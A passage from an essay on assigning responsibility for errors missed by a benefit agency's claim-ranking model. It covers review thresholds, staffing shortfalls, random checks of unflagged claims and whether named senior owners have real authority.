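| Threshold | Policy director | To set the score that justifies a review | The costs of reviews and missed errors, including costs to claimants | The threshold rests on costs they cannot defend |
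| Queue and staffing | Operations director | To move or hire reviewers, and to put a shortfall before the chief executive | How many claims above the threshold go unreviewed | Worthwhile reviews go undone and nobody above them hears of it |
| Individual review | Reviewer | To take enough time and decide against the score | The claimant's documents, the reason for the flag and the false-alarm rate | They miss an error that a careful person would have found in the time available |
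| Unflagged claims | Head of assurance | To order random checks and report the results directly to the board | The results of those checks | Nobody knows how many errors get through |

The head of assurance should work outside operations, because random checks take reviewers away from flagged claims. An operations director responsible for both assurance and operations could protect the team's figures by dropping the checks.

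These roles overlap because the working threshold depends on several owners, so the agency needs the chief executive to answer for the whole arrangement, much as a senior manager does in a British bank. The operations director would report that 150 worthwhile reviews go undone each week, and the chief executive would either fund them or accept the shortfall in writing.

Accepting it might be reasonable. The extra reviews would cost 7,500 a week, and if every claim only just met the threshold, finding the errors would be worth about the same. The reviews become more worthwhile the further the claims are above the threshold, and the chief executive should have those figures before deciding.

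### Who answers for one missed error

To test this division of responsibility, suppose one of the 20 missed errors was in the claim ranked 180th, which the model gave a 7% chance of containing a serious error. The model worked as intended and the claim met the policy director's threshold for review, so there is little to fault in either the model or the threshold. The operations director answers for the error if they never reported the shortfall, but the chief executive does if they knew of it and declined to hire more reviewers.

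Now suppose the error is in a claim ranked 600th, from a woman who rents out a room. The model gave it a 1% chance of error because it had learned almost nothing about people with lodgers. More reviewers would not have helped, because the claim was far below the threshold. If the agency did no random checks, the head of assurance is the first to answer for the error, unless they asked for checks and were refused. If checks had already found several errors among people with lodgers and the head of data did not change the model, responsibility passes to the head of data.

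The reviewer is not accountable for either error. The claimant would still have one place to complain, because she should not have to work out the agency's internal divisions before anyone corrects her payment.

No one deserves blame for some missed errors. A claim that really has a 1% chance of error will sometimes be wrong, even if the model is good, the costs are defensible and the agency tests its unflagged claims. Somebody still has to account for that error by explaining why the agency decided not to review such claims. Much of the disagreement about responsibility gaps comes from treating these cases as a failure to find the guilty person, when the claimant was unlucky and the agency has an owner who can explain the policy.

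### A more senior person to blame

The strongest doubt about this division is that it might only move the moral crumple zone to more senior staff, who would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A head of data who cannot withdraw the model is in the same position as a reviewer who cannot override it. TD Bank illustrates the risk, because its compliance officer had no direct authority over the head of technology.

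Even formal power to stop a system may be hard to use. By the agency's figures, switching off its model and selecting claims at random would cost another 25,000 a week in missed errors. Any owner who proposed this would face immediate opposition, especially if the fault affected only a small group of claimants. The agency could truthfully say that the owner was free to stop the model, even though everyone knew the owner would never do it.

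Smaller powers are often more realistic. Suppose 100 of the week's claims come from people with lodgers, and 12 of those contain a serious error. The head of data could keep the ranking but move ten reviews a week from the lowest-ranked flagged claims to ten of these 100, chosen at random. That would find slightly more errors, because the error rate is 12% among these claims and about 10% among the ones they replace. An owner who can do this without asking anyone has useful control, even if switching off the whole model would need the chief executive's agreement.

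A senior owner also has some advantages that a reviewer lacks. They see totals as well as individual files, can refuse the post if its conditions are impossible, and can ask in writing for money or a pause. Under a standard such as "reasonable steps", a refused request protects the owner and becomes evidence about whoever refused it, but only if the record survives and an outside body eventually reads it. The owner could still lose their job for asking, which is a good reason to give the head of assurance a direct line to the board.

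The objection is therefore right about owners who have only a title, but it does not show that naming an owner never works. An agency can check whether its named owner, the head of data, has real authority before anything goes wrong by asking them to restrict the model for one team for a morning. If they need the operations director's permission first, the agency has named the wrong person.
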